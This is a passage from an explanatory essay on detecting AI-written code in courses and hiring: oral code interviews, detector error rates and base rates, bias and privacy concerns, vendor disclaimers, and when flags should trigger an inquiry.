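A teacher can ask questions whose answers are not in the file and follow up on a vague answer. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to identify a machine by asking it questions. The teacher can choose the next question to distinguish between the remaining explanations, while a detector can only examine the file.

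*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a course that permits AI and ends with such a defense. The instructor removes all comments beforehand, because generated code comes with an explanation that a student could read aloud. The student walks through two or three parts of the code, points to the line that implements Newton's second law, and predicts which plots would change if the mass doubled. A student could practice with a chatbot, but anyone who practiced enough to answer the questions would have learned the material.

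That is good for teaching but awkward for an investigation, because neither passing nor failing the interview shows whether the student wrote the code. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked students in an open online course questions about small programs they had just submitted. A third struggled to explain them, and this was before ChatGPT. Some may have copied the code from elsewhere, but beginners also reach working programs by trial and error.

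This weakens the inference from a poor explanation to guilt. Take the class in which 10 of 200 students used a model, so that about 9 of the flagged students did and 9 or 10 did not. Suppose that a third of the honest ones fail to explain their code, in line with Lehtinen and colleagues' result, and that 80% of the others fail (an invented figure):

| Flagged students | Cannot explain the code | Can explain it |
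|---|---|---|
| Used a model | about 7 | about 2 |
| Wrote it themselves | about 3 | about 6 |

When a student's code is flagged and the student then fails to explain it, a language model wrote the code about 70% of the time. Three of the ten students who failed both checks wrote their own code, and they need help with loops rather than a hearing.

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used a language model to question 247 students about their own submissions in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University that allowed AI. Students had 16 minutes to answer three typed questions about specific lines. The model scored their understanding and separately rated whether they talked about the code like its author. Staff received the authorship rating, but it never affected the grade.

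One student's code showed strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern across four files. The student explained it well and scored 92, and the system recorded authorship as established. Another student could not explain a `break` statement, claimed that the loop kept running after it, and then said they had not written that line. The system scored that student 69 and passed the case to staff. The student's statement makes the second finding convincing. The first is less convincing because someone who had carefully studied generated code could give the same answers. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the grades with those of human examiners.

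Students' understanding of their code can also change while their AI use stays the same. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that some student teams understood their code better after instructors pointed out the problem, while still using AI heavily.

Cost is the main objection to interviews, and the one computing teachers raised most consistently at the workshop behind *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams, which took about 180 staff hours. *Code Interviews* (2024) describes a Python data science course that held five-minute interviews every week by assigning three teaching assistants to each group of 30 students. The automated exams at Bar-Ilan averaged at most $1.37 each in model fees, which makes it realistic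 to question every student.

An interviewer can misjudge a candidate as well as the code. Washington State University warns its hiring committees that a candidate who pauses or asks to hear the question again may only need time to think.

### Fairness and privacy

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from prose. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. According to Schnell, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of these human-written essays as AI-generated, and all seven agreed on 18 of them. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate dropped to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors.

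Those detectors are now old. Schnell also cites a 2024 study of graduate admission tests that found no such disadvantage with detectors built for those essays. *Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that many comparisons don't separate language background from topic and writing habits. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' prose for AI output.

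No published study seems to have measured whether code detectors wrongly flag some groups of programmers more often than others. The results for essays may not apply to code, because Python's keywords are the same for everyone and a limited English vocabulary affects a loop less than a paragraph. A limited vocabulary could still affect names and comments, and experienced students in beginners' courses may also be at risk of being wrongly flagged, as the section on student assignments explained. A school could check for both problems by calculating the false-positive rate for each group in its own test samples.

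Process records could also be unfair. Davalos and Zhang want schools to measure false-positive rates by group before using these records, since first- and second-language writers pause and type differently. HackerRank reports that its AI tools have undergone an independent bias audit, but the first year's audit used test data instead of candidates' historical data.

Recording also means watching people while they learn. Tran and colleagues surveyed a class of 158 about Provena and received 73 usable responses, which may leave out the students who disliked it most. Of the respondents, 70% would be happy to keep using it, 22% felt pressure from the recording, and half worried that it would misread their normal habits as suspicious. One student who combined commands by guesswork feared that this would look like AI, though such experimenting is a normal part of learning. Only 56% said they understood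 what data the tool collected, and some had not known that it recorded them.

Davalos and Zhang propose telling students in advance what the software logs and showing them the same timeline that the instructor sees. They also found that they could recognize simulated wholesale pasting from the sizes and times of changes, even when these were saved only every 45 seconds. A school therefore has little reason to store every keystroke for that purpose. HackerRank requires candidates to consent before taking a test with AI plagiarism detection, but consent means little when candidates could lose the job by refusing.

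### What a flag may be used for

The companies that sell these tools do not claim that a flag proves cheating. CodeSignal's *Using Suspicion Score* tells employers that a "Yes" does not mean the person definitely cheated, and that even a high score is no guarantee. HackerRank states that human oversight "remains crucial". Codility's *Detecting AI Cheating* describes raising overlap with known AI solutions "for human review". HireVue, another testing company, calls its similarity result "not a definitive indicator of plagiarism" in *What is Code Similarity?*, and in *Plagiarism CodeVue Interviews* it suggests live coding or an on-site interview when doubts remain about a promising candidate.

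Such warnings also protect the seller, and an employer in a hurry can ignore them, though the law may make that riskier. According to HackerRank, New York City's law on automated hiring tools probably applies if an employer there automatically rejects flagged candidates, but probably doesn't if the flag is only one of many factors. If the law applies, the employer would have to notify candidates, let them request an alternative process or accommodation, and make a bias audit available. In Europe, the AI Act treats education as a high-risk area because badly designed systems can entrench discrimination, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026).

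Universities and their advisers take a similar position. Purdue advises against relying on a detector alone, and Racovan and colleagues never treat a high score as evidence of misconduct. Instructors at North Carolina State did not use Provena to accuse anyone during its trial, because nobody had yet evaluated its accuracy. In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe tells institutions that a detector's result cannot establish whether a student used AI.

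Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so a panel must find it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. Taken alone, the flag in the first example meets that standard if 40 classmates used a model (82%) and just misses it if 10 did (49%). It would be strange for the verdict to depend on what the rest of the class did. A panel needs evidence about this student, such as a saved version of the code containing a chatbot's reply, and needs to hear the student's explanation.

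Deciding about one person's code also requires showing that the person broke a rule. Schnell separates four claims: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this person used the machine, and doing so broke the rules. A detector provides evidence about the first and perhaps the second. Even if a model wrote the code, a student may have copied it from a friend who used the model, or accepted completions that the course allows.

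### Whether to use detectors on individuals

The best argument for detectors is that teachers have limited time to interview students. Suppose a teacher can interview 44 of her 200 students, and 40 of the 200 used a model. If she picks students at random, she will meet about 9 of those 40. If she picks the 44 students a detector flags, she will meet 36. When only 10 students used a model, the 18 or 19 flagged students include 9 of them, while a random group of that size would include about one. The interview takes a few minutes of an honest student's time and may get a struggling student help before the exam. Argus shows that this can work in a large course. Reviewing a student's raw files without it took over ten minutes, several times as long as reviewing with it.

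The best argument against detectors is that an inquiry does not reliably correct their mistakes. Some honest students will explain their code badly, especially if they can tell that the teacher already suspects them. The same students may face questions after every assignment because their style has not changed. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues that there is no independent way to check a detector's verdict on a particular text, which leaves these students with little to dispute. A supervised test would avoid these harms because it shows whether a student can program without anyone having to work out who wrote the code.

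The argument against using a detector is stronger wherever everyone can take the same supervised test or interview. An employer who will watch every finalist write code has almost nothing to gain from flagging their take-home projects. In a course with several hundred students and few staff, a detector can reasonably help decide whom to talk to first. The teacher should also invite some unflagged students at random and ask everyone the same kinds of questions. That way an invitation isn't an accusation, and the random interviews give the teacher some idea of how many honest students can't explain their own code.
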